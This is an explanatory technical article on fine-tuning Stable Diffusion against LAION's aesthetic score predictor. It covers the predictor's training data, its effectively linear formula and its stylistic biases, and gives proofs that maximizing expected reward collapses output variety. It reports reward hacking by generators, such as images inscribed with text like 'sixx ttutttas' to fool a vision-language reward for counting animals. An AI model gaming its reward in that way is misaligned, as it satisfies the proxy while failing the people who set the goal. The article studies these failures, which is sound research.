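# How Diffusion Models Exploit Aesthetic Score Predictors

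## Background: image generators and training them on a score

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. They learn from huge numbers of captioned images on the web, so their output resembles those images, including the dull ones. To get better-looking pictures, researchers often add a second round of training, called fine-tuning, in which a separate model scores each generated picture and the generator's weights are adjusted to raise the score. Many researchers use the aesthetic predictor that LAION, a non-profit, released in 2022, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raises this score easily, but it also makes the pictures worse if it goes on long enough.

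The usual demonstration uses the names of 45 common animals, such as cat and llama, as prompts. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these prompts to maximize the aesthetic score. The model's images changed from naturalistic pictures, much like photographs, to artistic drawings. The paper's pictures come from a hand-picked checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training), the last before the output began to deteriorate, so they don't show the deterioration. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, ran several methods on the same prompts and let them continue. The images improved at first, but eventually the methods repeatedly produced very similar pictures with high scores. The full sequence, from photographs to artwork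 to one repeated picture, therefore combines two studies that used the same prompts and base model.

Researchers still use this setup. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) includes the animal prompts and the aesthetic score, and tests mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) apply the same predictor to newer generators that need only one to four steps per image. *PAST* (2026), a paper on shortening the generation process, describes the underlying problem as unresolved.

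### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns by removing noise. In its original training, a program takes a real image x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and has the network predict which noise went in. The mixture at noise level t is

xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

where αₜ says how much of the image remains and σₜ how much noise there is. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction, ε̂.

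Generation runs this the other way. The sampler, the procedure that produces the image, starts from pure noise with no picture underneath. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current mixture. Subtracting that prediction gives a rough guess at the finished image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ ε̂) / αₜ

The sampler then mixes this guess with a little less noise than before and repeats. Black's and Clark's groups both used 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) found in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the early steps largely determine what sort of picture it will be and the later ones add fine detail.

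The network takes the prompt, written c in the formulas below, as an extra input at every step. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws. With the DDIM sampler, which Clark and colleagues used, the only random draw is the starting noise, so the same prompt and seed always give the same image. Other samplers add fresh noise at each step, and the seed fixes that too. Researchers usually use "variety" to mean how much a model's images for one prompt differ from seed to seed.

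Classifier-free guidance makes the prompt count for more. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

w · ε̂(with prompt) + (1 − w) · ε̂(without prompt)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction. Black and colleagues set w to 5. Clark and colleagues report a weight of 7.5, but their formula has 1 + w in front of the first term, so taken literally their 7.5 would be 8.5 in the notation above. Guidance also affects variety, and *DiffExp* (2025) adjusts the guidance strength during fine-tuning to get more diverse samples. We can therefore attribute a measured loss of variety to the fine-tuning only if the guidance weight was the same before and after.

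### The objective, and two ways to climb it

Fine-tuning on a score has a short mathematical statement. Write θ for the generator's weights, p_θ(x₀ | c) for the distribution of images it produces for prompt c, and r for the reward, the number that training tries to raise. The objective is

J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ], with c drawn from the training prompts and x₀ from p_θ(x₀ | c).

In words: pick a prompt, generate an image, score it, and average over many such draws. Training changes θ to push that average up.

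The average does not reward variety, because two pictures that each score 7 contribute the same amount whether they are different pictures or copies of each other. The formula also has no term that keeps the generator near its starting point. And although r can in general depend on the prompt, the aesthetic predictor scores only the image. If a harbour at sunset and a hedgehog get the same score, this objective treats them as equally good answers to the prompt "hedgehog". The generator keeps producing hedgehogs for that prompt because the base model learned to match pictures to prompts in its original training.

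There are two families of methods for climbing J. Policy-gradient fine-tuning, of which DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, is the standard example, uses only the value of the reward. It rests on the identity

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · ∇ log p_θ(x₀ | c) ]

which in practice means: generate a batch, score it, and make the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. (DDPO compares each score with the running average for its prompt, so steps that led to below-average images become less probable.) When the sampler adds Gaussian noise at each step, a program can compute the probability of every step exactly. The reward itself can be anything that returns a number, even the size of the compressed file. Reward backpropagation, as in the DRaFT method of Clark and colleagues, needs more from the reward. The aesthetic predictor is a neural network on top of an image encoder, so one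 can calculate how the score would change with each pixel. The chain rule then carries that information back through the decoder and some or all of the denoising steps to the weights. Policy gradients learn that a picture scored 6.2; backpropagation also gets the direction in which to alter it. To compare runs across both families, researchers count reward queries, the number of images scored during training.

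### LoRA and KL divergence

Many of these runs do not change the generator's original weights at all. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W₀ and adds a small trainable path beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

B and A are thin matrices. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the inner dimension is 8, the value Clark and colleagues used for their smaller runs, training adjusts 16,000 numbers and leaves the million in W₀ unchanged. After training, a user can multiply BA by a factor between 0 and 1 to blend the base model with the fine-tuned one. Jena and colleagues report severe loss of variety with LoRA as well, so training a small number of weights does not by itself prevent it.

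To say how far a fine-tuned model has moved, researchers use the KL divergence between its distribution of images and the base model's:

KL(p_θ ‖ p_base) = E[ log( p_θ(x₀ | c) / p_base(x₀ | c) ) ], with x₀ drawn from p_θ.

The KL divergence is zero when the fine-tuned and base models have the same distribution, and it is large when the fine-tuned model often produces images that the base model would almost never make. Subtracting a multiple of it from the expected reward gives a common variant of the objective, E[r] − β · KL, where a larger β penalizes differences from the base model more heavily.

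No closed formula for this quantity is known for diffusion models, so Jena and colleagues use an upper bound, which amounts to summing the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions over the denoising steps. They had to choose β by trial and error, with a separate training run for each setting. With PickScore, another model of human preference, as the reward, they got good images from the larger SDXL model at a setting of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that a penalty for moving away from the base model also slows real improvement, because the base model is usually not very good by the standard in question. Black and colleagues used no penalty, citing earlier work suggesting that it may achieve no more than stopping training early.

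### Reward hacking, overoptimization and collapse

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. Black and colleagues found an especially clear case when they trained a generator with a different reward. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write words on the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, instead of learning to count, and the vision-language model treated the writing as evidence of the number.

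He and colleagues formally define when a proxy is hackable. Let R be the true goal and R̃ the proxy that training maximizes. R̃ is hackable if some generator that does best on R̃ does worse on R than the base model did. For the aesthetic score, the true goal is presumably that people like the pictures. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines hacking in those terms, as scores going up while humans judge the images to be worse.

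Overoptimization is the stage of a training run in which the reward keeps rising while the images get worse by the standard the reward is meant to measure. It can begin well before the formal definition of reward hacking applies, because a model that has passed its best checkpoint and is getting worse with every update may still produce better images than it did at the start.

The shift from photographs to drawings is harder to classify. The prompt "cat" does not specify a photograph, and people may well prefer the drawings, but someone who wanted a photograph is now less likely to get one.

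Collapse is the loss of variety until different seeds, and eventually different prompts, give nearly the same image. Much of the literature also calls this "reward hacking", but researchers disagree about its cause. Clark and colleagues attribute it to deficiencies in the reward, which suggests that a better predictor would help. Jena and colleagues argue that it is an unavoidable consequence of maximizing an expected reward. If there is no limit on what the generator can represent, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. Jena's group seems to be right, because J contains no term for variety and even a perfect predictor of single-image quality would score one image highest. A bad predictor can make that image an ugly one. Their result describes the end point of an ideal optimization, so it doesn't establish how quickly a real run gets there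 or which image it ends on.

### Three failures to keep apart

**Loss of variety** can occur even when every picture is likeable, as when a model produces the same lovely cat each time it is prompted with "cat". A higher score does not always come with less variety. On the aesthetic task, *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with variants of another method, LOOP, using four animal prompts. PPO produced the least varied images for all four. One LOOP variant reached the highest reward while keeping its images more diverse than PPO's, so how much variety is lost for a given score depends partly on the algorithm.

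**Loss of prompt fidelity** means that the image no longer matches its prompt. One-word animal prompts rarely reveal this loss, since almost any picture of the right animal matches. Longer prompts can reveal more because they include details such as a number, a colour or an activity. Researchers therefore use additional metrics that play no part in the training. *Do Less, Achieve More* measures fidelity with CLIPScore, the similarity between an image and its prompt according to the CLIP model. It measures variety with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and one other metric. Shin and colleagues measured the loss of both fidelity and variety in one experiment. They trained SANA-Sprint, a recent four-step generator, on the aesthetic score with a policy-gradient method, Flow-GRPO. The score rose, but LPIPS diversity and ImageReward both fell substantially.

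ImageReward is a model of human preference that takes the prompt into account. Shin and colleagues read it as a measure of fidelity, whereas *Do Less, Achieve More* uses it to assess human preference and aesthetic impression. A drop in ImageReward shows that something has gone wrong, but it does not show whether the pictures match the prompt less well or have become worse as pictures.

An aesthetic predictor can fail, giving scores that no longer track what people like, even when the generator has not been fine-tuned. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports an experiment that optimized an image's starting noise for the aesthetic score, without constraining the noise to stay normally distributed. As the aesthetic score rose, the scores from two preference models, ImageReward and HPSv2, fell steadily. A loss of variety across the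 generator's output can't explain this, because the experiment changed the noise and left the generator as it was. However, ImageReward and HPSv2 are also predictors, and no people rated the results.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested the aesthetic predictor on 202 human-annotated pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image was clean and the other had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs or objects that melt into each other. The predictor gave the clean image the higher score in 84 pairs, or 42%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. ImageReward did so in 68% of the same pairs. The test is narrow, because the set is small and curated and the labels record defects rather than how much people liked the images. It does show that the aesthetic score mostly misses defects that people notice, so a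 generator can produce more of them during training without losing any reward.

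## The LAION predictor examined: training data, formula and tastes

Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, originally built the aesthetic predictor to pick out good-looking images from LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion web images and their captions that LAION had gathered by 2022. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) describes his models as predicting the rating people gave when asked "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" But most of the training images came from a photography contest, where voters were answering a different question.

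### Three sets of ratings

Version 1 was trained on 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images, though LAION's project page lists 4,000, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a dataset that volunteers produced by typing prompts into a bot on the chat service Discord and rating the images it generated.

Most fine-tuning papers use version 2. Schuhmann lists its data as 176,000 image-rating pairs from SAC, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from AVA. SAC had grown since version 1, and AVA is an older dataset that computer-vision researchers had copied from the contest site dpchallenge.com. Schuhmann added the logos so that the model could tell attractive lettering from ugly lettering. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) counted the images in the three datasets and worked out who had rated them.

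| Dataset | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (contest photographs) | 255,530 | 201 | members of dpchallenge.com, 2002 to 2012 |
| SAC (AI-generated images) | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Later papers give different sizes for this training set. Black and colleagues give 176,000 human ratings. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SEIKO method, gives more than 400,000 and says that Black's group used the same predictor. The smaller number covers SAC alone, since 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each come to about 176,000, and Biderman gives the same total in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*. But the version 2 weights file has "sac+logos+ava1" in its name, so the training data included all three sets.

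The larger number is therefore right if "ratings" means one average score per image. Taylor's table adds up to 428,632 images. The number of logos is uncertain, because the announcement mentions 15,000 and the published dataset, Schuhmann's *aesthetic-logo-ratings*, has about 26,700 rows, but the total passes 400,000 either way. Counting individual votes would give about 54 million, nearly all of them from AVA. Those votes don't give AVA extra weight, because the predictor learned from each image's average score. A photograph with 200 votes counts as one example, the same as a generated picture that one person rated.

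Averaging also removes information. Voters on dpchallenge.com judged each photograph against the theme of its contest, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest may not mean the same as a 6 in another. The AVA paper reports that photographs in contests with negative themes like fear tended to get lower scores, so a model trained on the raw averages could learn to score frightening pictures low. It also reports that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs. A photograph that half the voters love and half dislike can get the same average as one that everybody finds ordinary, and the predictor cannot tell them apart.

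The SAC ratings have a different weakness: they came mostly from a small group. Taylor and colleagues report that the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of them. The dataset's documentation warns that the participants were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts whose taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

Black and colleagues observe that the highest-rated images are mostly artwork, even though 60% of the training set is photographs. Averaging probably explains this. The mean of 200 contest votes will rarely come close to 10, while a picture rated by a single Discord user can score a 10 because there are no other votes to lower it. If so, the top of the training scale consists largely of AI-generated art that one person rated highly.

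The wording of the question seems to matter less than who answered it. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) had crowdworkers judge images using LAION's question and alternatives that have more support in the psychology of aesthetics. These included a differently worded question, ranking several images, and choosing between two. LAION's question did better than ranking and as well as the other alternatives. The samples were small and every picture showed a building.

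### The formula

The predictor takes its input from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on web images and their descriptions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its description. LAION used the ViT-L/14 variant, which represents an image as 768 numbers, called its CLIP embedding.

In the code LAION published, version 1 is a single layer on top of CLIP. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the CLIP embedding by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant to produce one score. Version 2 looks like a much bigger model, since it passes the embedding through layers of 1024, 128, 64, 16 and finally 1 unit. The code for these layers is also in pyiqa, an open-source library of image-quality measures that loads LAION's weights. There, each of the first three layers is followed by dropout, which switches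 off random units during training and does nothing when the model scores an image. Neural networks usually also have an activation function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU lines are still in the pyiqa code, but they are commented out, so the program skips them.

Without activation functions, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

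h₁ = W₁e + b₁, h₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, h₃ = W₃h₂ + b₃, h₄ = W₄h₃ + b₄, s = W₅h₄ + b₅

Here e is the embedding and s the score. Substituting each line into the next gives

s = (W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁)e + (W₅W₄W₃W₂b₁ + W₅W₄W₃b₂ + W₅W₄b₃ + W₅b₄ + b₅)

The product in the first bracket is a single row of 768 numbers, which we can call w. Everything in the second bracket adds up to one number, b. So the whole network reduces to

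s = w · e + b

The five layers have 927,969 trained parameters, but 769 would be enough to compute the same function. The extra layers and the dropout may have affected which w training produced, but version 2 has the same form as version 1.

Before the first layer, the code divides the embedding by its own length, so e always has length 1. This means that an image cannot get a higher score just by producing larger numbers in CLIP, because only the direction of e counts. If φ is the angle between e and w, the formula becomes

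s = ‖w‖ cos φ + b

and since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the score must lie between b − ‖w‖ and b + ‖w‖. These limits come from the weights. They have nothing to do with the 1-to-10 scale the raters used, and the code does not cut scores off at 10. An image would reach the upper limit only if its embedding pointed exactly along w, and there may be no such image, so the highest score a real picture can get is probably lower.

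The difference in score between two images is w · (e₁ − e₂), whatever the images show. Turning an embedding towards w always raises the score, and w is the same for every prompt, so a hedgehog picture and a harbour picture have the same target. CLIP is not linear, so the pixel changes that bring the hedgehog's embedding closer to w may differ from those that work for the harbour. But the formula cannot add judgments that depend on context, such as that soft light improves a portrait and ruins a diagram, so any such judgment must already be in the CLIP embedding.

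The code also confirms that the prompt doesn't affect the score, since the scoring function never calls CLIP's text network. The score can still depend on a picture's subject, because the embedding carries information about what the picture shows. For the prompt "hedgehog", the predictor might well score a hedgehog in a mountain landscape higher than one on a kitchen floor.

### Why LAION kept the linear model

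Schuhmann tried networks with activation functions, and some had slightly lower error on the ratings. camenduru's copy of the repository, *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, still has a ReLU version next to a linear one. Schuhmann kept the linear model because he thought it gave the most appealing results when he used it to rank images from LAION-5B. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found through an old Discord message, he explains that it "worked best just from visual inspection". He also relied on his "subjective taste" to choose the mixture of training data, and included each dataset once.

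This was a defensible way to choose a filter. The raters had seen contest photographs, AI pictures and logos, while the web is full of product shots and stock images, so a model with slightly lower error on the ratings might not have sorted web images better. But Schuhmann judged how the models sorted existing pictures. His inspection did not test how they would score pictures from a generator in training, which produces new pictures and changes them in response to the score.

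High scores are rare. Of the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions, version 2 gives 600 million a score of 5 or more, 12 million a score of 6 or more, and 625,000 a score of 6.5 or more, which puts an image scoring 6.5 in the top 1 in 3,800. Version 1 scored images higher. By LAION's figures, it gave about 15% of the English-captioned images a score above 6, compared with 0.5% under version 2. A remark on LAION's project page that images above 8 are "very artistic" refers to version 1, which put about 3.4 million English-captioned images in that range, and it can't be applied to the scores in fine-tuning papers. Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an average of about 8.2 under version 2, far above 6.5.

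Schuhmann reports that the team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser trained Stable Diffusion 1 on the images that this predictor scored at 5 or more, roughly the top quarter. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 on the aesthetic score therefore applies the same preferences a second time, and much more strongly. Because of this filtering, the score is also a poor way to compare Stable Diffusion 1 with generators whose training images were selected by a different filter.

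### How well a linear model predicts ratings

A linear formula on CLIP embeddings predicts the ratings of contest photographs surprisingly well. Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, trained one on about 230,000 AVA photographs and tested it on 25,551 others. The correlation between the predicted and actual average ratings was 0.69, so the formula accounted for a little under half of the variation. It correctly classified 80% of the photographs as averaging above or below 5, though always answering "above" would have been right 70% of the time.

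Hentschel and colleagues used a smaller CLIP variant than LAION's, so these figures are only a guide to the LAION predictor, but they help to locate its weak point. When they retrained the whole CLIP image network on the ratings, the correlation rose only to 0.74. When they kept the linear formula and replaced CLIP with a network trained to name objects, it fell to 0.59. The predictor's accuracy evidently comes mostly from CLIP, probably because CLIP was trained on language and people often write whether a picture is beautiful or awful. CLIP could even rank the photographs with no training on ratings, by their similarity to phrases with words like "outstanding" and "horrible", although the correlation was then only 0.55.

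All of this concerns photographs from the same contest site as the training data. Offerman compared the predictor's scores with how much crowdworkers liked pictures of buildings and found partial agreement. The clearest mismatches were among images with extreme ratings. This is one small study, but fine-tuning pushes a generator toward extreme scores. In the test by Hong's group, the predictor did worse than chance on generated images with visible defects.

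### What the predictor likes

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two large art collections. The first was WikiArt, with 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits, 5.87 for landscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings. The first three genres make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Among styles, Impressionism, Realism and Romanticism scored highest, while Pop Art and Abstract Expressionism were near the bottom. One of Picasso's 762 works and none of Dalí's 479 scored 6.5 or more.

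The predictor clearly favoured Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two painters of French city scenes, giving 376 of their 384 works a score of 6.5 or more. This share is large enough to distort the result for cityscapes as a whole. If WikiArt labels all their pictures as cityscapes, only about 4% of other painters' cityscapes reached 6.5, about the same share as for landscapes. The high scores for cityscapes may therefore reflect these two painters' work more than the subject.

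The second collection was 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, the Japanese landscape printmakers, had more high-scoring works than any other artists. Some of the museum's departments compare as follows.

| Department | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
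|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 of 6,685 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 of 37,709 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 of 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor judges art by white, Western tastes, but their table more clearly supports a preference for flat pictures. European sculpture and decorative arts score about the same as the arts of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, has the lowest median in the museum. The low-scoring departments tend to hold objects, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for two-dimensional, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. There could well be a cultural bias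 too, given who the raters were, but measuring it would require comparing paintings from different cultures.

The audit also tested captions in the LAION collection that the predictor had selected, to see whether images whose captions contain a given word reach 6.5 more or less often than chance would predict. Captions with "woman" or "women" were over-represented among the high scorers, more than any other identity term tested, and captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were under-represented. Some of the counts are tiny, with 26 high-scoring captions for the Latino terms and 9 for "transgender". Captions are also only indirect evidence of the predictor's tastes, because it scores images without using them. The predictor may favour pictures of women, or it may favour a kind of picture, such as the posed portrait, whose captions mention women more often. Either way, a generator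 trained on the score could shift towards pictures of women when the prompt leaves the choice open.

The weakest claim in the audit is that the predictor could be "more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". In the museum's collection, European paintings were about seven times as likely as photographs to score 6.5 or more, and in WikiArt the Impressionists did slightly better than the Realists. The first comparison isn't conclusive, because a museum's photographs are not typical modern photographs. But "pictures of recognizable scenes and people, often painted" fits the results better than "photorealism".

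### Later predictors

According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model as of January 2026, although Schuhmann had invited others to try newer versions of CLIP and larger sets of ratings. People still download the old one. Hugging Face lists more than 14,000 downloads in a month for one copy of the weights, shunk031's *aesthetics-predictor-v2-sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*.

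Other developers have built aesthetic predictors with a different image network or different training data. Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, which has no connection with LAION despite the numbering, replaces CLIP with a newer image network called SigLIP. The open-source project *aesthetics scorer* keeps CLIP but trains on images from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion output, with ratings from users of AI Horde, a volunteer service for running image generators. This data should suit it better to judging generated pictures than a training set of mostly contest photographs would. Both predictors still take only the image as input, so unlike ImageReward, neither can detect when a generator stops following its prompt.

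Taylor and colleagues think any single number for beauty will be deeply flawed, so a better predictor would not be enough. They want researchers to measure describable properties instead, such as how photorealistic an image is or which visual culture it draws on. Using these measures for fine-tuning would at least make the target explicit, but a generator could still overdo whichever property the researcher chose.

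### From ranking pictures to training on the score

The audit does not explain why, in the animal experiment by Black and colleagues, a generator trained on the predictor shifted from photographs to drawings. If the predictor measured photorealism, training on it should have produced more convincing photographs.

One possible explanation is that the highest ratings in the training data went mostly to AI art, so w may point towards that kind of picture. Another is that the audit and the training run compare different things. The audit ranks a street scene against an abstract canvas, while a generator given the prompt "llama" mostly produces different pictures of llamas. A painted llama can outscore a photographed one even if photographs score well overall. The base model may also contribute, because training can only reinforce pictures the generator is able to make, and a painterly style may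 be easier to reach than a better photograph. Anyone can compute w from the released weights, but that isn't enough to determine which of these effects is largest. Scoring photographs and paintings of the same animals would help, by showing whether the predictor already gives the paintings higher scores before the generator is trained against it.

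## Mathematical arguments for why the score drives images together

Because the aesthetic predictor never reads the prompt, the reward is a function r(x) of the image alone, and the objective from the background section becomes

J = E[ r(x) ], with c drawn from the training prompts and x from p(x | c).

Suppose that training could give the generator any distribution of images, and let x* be the image with the highest score. For each prompt, the expected reward is an average of scores, so it can't exceed the score of x*, and it equals that score only if the generator always produces x*. Since r does not depend on c, x* is the same for "wolf", "hedgehog" and every other prompt, so the generator that maximizes this objective outputs x* for all of them.

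### Why an average gives no credit for variety

Suppose a generator can produce only three images for the prompt "wolf": a wolf at dusk that scores 6.8, a wolf in snow that scores 6.7, and a harbour that scores 6.9. If it produces the two wolves equally often, its expected reward is 6.75. Producing only the wolf at dusk raises the expected reward to 6.8, and producing only the harbour raises it to 6.9.

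The expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from the snow picture to the dusk picture raises the expected reward by 0.001, whether the snow picture makes up half of the output or almost none of it. Because the reward has no term that favors rare pictures, maximizing it reduces the probability of the snow picture to zero.

### The proof that collapse is optimal

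Jena and colleagues prove the same result for a continuous space of images. For one prompt, they maximize ∫ p(x) r(x) dx under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the usual device for handling such a constraint, turns the problem into maximizing

∫ p(x) (r(x) − λ) dx + λ

The derivative with respect to p(x) is r(x) − λ. Setting it to zero everywhere would require all images to have the same score, so the solution has to come from the fact that probabilities can't be negative. Where r(x) is below λ, lowering p(x) helps until it reaches zero. If r(x) were above λ anywhere, raising p(x) there would help without limit, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. So λ must equal the highest score, and all the probability sits on the image that attains it:

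p*(x | c) = δ(x − x*)

The symbol δ stands for a distribution concentrated on a single point. If several images share the top score, any mixture of them is also optimal.

The proof by Jena et al. needs three assumptions: the generator can represent any distribution, training reaches the optimum, and the reward is not flat at its maximum, meaning that no broad set of images ties for first place. They assume nothing about the training algorithm or what the reward measures. The reward r can also depend on the prompt, in which case each prompt has its own x*.

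Jena's group mention flatness only briefly, but it can matter. If a researcher capped the reward so that every score above 7 counted as 7, all images above the cap would tie, and a generator could produce any mixture of them without losing reward. The aesthetic predictor has no such cap, but its score depends only on the CLIP embedding, so images with identical embeddings always tie. Strictly, then, the optimum for this predictor need not keep any variety that affects the score, but some differences that CLIP ignores could survive.

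The proof also explains why adding randomness to the reward doesn't help. Clark and colleagues still got collapse after randomly switching off 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training. Jena's group point out that averaging over the random choices gives another fixed function of the image, so the same proof applies. Because the predictor's layers are linear and standard dropout scales up the units that remain, this average is exactly the original score.

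### Reward or objective?

Clark and colleagues attribute collapse to the reward, while Jena and colleagues attribute it to the objective. We can separate the two explanations by imagining a reward that measures liking perfectly, so that r(x) is exactly the average rating people would give picture x if they saw it by itself, with no prompt.

Maximizing this reward would still produce the same picture for every seed and every prompt, even though the score would always match human liking. People would like that picture more than any other. If the perfect measure also took the prompt into account, "wolf" and "hedgehog" would get different pictures, but each prompt would still get only one.

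| Reward | Different seeds, same prompt | Different prompts | Would people like the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure of liking, blind to the prompt | one picture | one picture | yes |
| Perfect measure of liking, given the prompt | one picture | usually different pictures | yes |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | one picture | one picture | not necessarily |

Images can also be varied but wrongly scored. An objective that protects variety could produce a thousand different wolves, many with duplicated limbs that the aesthetic predictor often fails to penalize.

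The two failures therefore have different causes. The objective causes the loss of variety between seeds, as Jena's group argue. Clark's explanation fits the gap between the score and what people like. It also fits the loss of differences between prompts, since a reward that takes the prompt as input can penalize an image of a harbour when the prompt asked for a wolf.

A defender of Clark's view could reply that a reward is deficient if it doesn't account for repetition. People do tire of seeing the same wolf forty times. But a score computed from one image can't measure repetition, so the reward would have to be computed from several images together, which changes the objective. Clark's group tried this by adding a term for the dissimilarity between pairs of images in the same training batch. With a large weight on this term, the batches became more varied, but the aesthetic score fell and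 some images became overly stylized. The proof doesn't cover such a reward, which fits Jena's diagnosis, but the result also shows that making images more different doesn't by itself make them good.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The more common change to the objective is the KL penalty from the background section. With p₀(x | c) for the base model's distribution, the penalized objective for one prompt, E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀), splits into three terms:

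E[ r(x) ] + β · E[ log p₀(x | c) ] − β · E[ log p(x | c) ]

The last term is β times the entropy of p, which grows as the generator spreads its probability over more images, so the objective now rewards variety. The middle term rewards images that the base model would make for this prompt, so the prompt matters again even though r does not depend on it.

This objective also has an exact solution:

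p*(x | c) = p₀(x | c) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rearrange the objective as β · log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). Only the second part depends on p, and it is best when p equals p*.

The result comes from research on language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), published two years before Jena's proof, discusses the collapse of a model's distribution and proposes including the preservation of that distribution in the reward. It interprets p* as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) contains the derivation, and *SuperHF* (2023) writes the optimum with β in the same place as above.

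The formula tilts the base model's distribution by multiplying each image's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When β is very large, this factor is nearly the same for all images, so the base model hardly changes. As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring images and the result approaches the collapsed optimum. At intermediate values of β, the tilted model has a different distribution for each prompt because p₀ differs.

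### How far does a wolf have to move?

Black and colleagues report scores for the prompt "wolf" that give a rough idea of how large this tilt is in practice. Fifty images from the base model had a mean aesthetic score of 5.95, with a standard error of 0.03. After DDPO training with 20,000 reward queries, the mean was 6.63.

A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so the standard deviation of the base model's scores was about 0.03 × √50 = 0.21. The mean after training, 6.63, is therefore (6.63 − 5.95) / 0.21, or about 3.2, standard deviations above the base model's mean of 5.95. If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution, it produces a wolf scoring 6.63 or more about once in 1,500 images.

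For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean score by σ²/β and leaves the spread of scores unchanged. A rise of 0.68 corresponds to β ≈ 0.066, and the KL divergence is

KL = 0.68² / (2σ²) ≈ 5.1 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Keeping only one in every 170 of the base model's images would also produce a divergence of 5.1 nats. The tilt gives the smallest divergence for a given mean score, so any model that averages 6.63 must diverge from the base model by at least 5.1 nats, and the model that DDPO produced may have diverged much more.

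The gain therefore looks compatible with much variety. If the base model can draw millions of noticeably different wolves, keeping one in 170 still leaves many thousands. A run that reached 6.63 with only a handful of different pictures would have lost far more variety than the score required. However, the KL divergence grows with the square of the gain, so doubling the gain, to a mean of about 7.3, would take 20.6 nats, the equivalent of keeping one image in more than 800 million.

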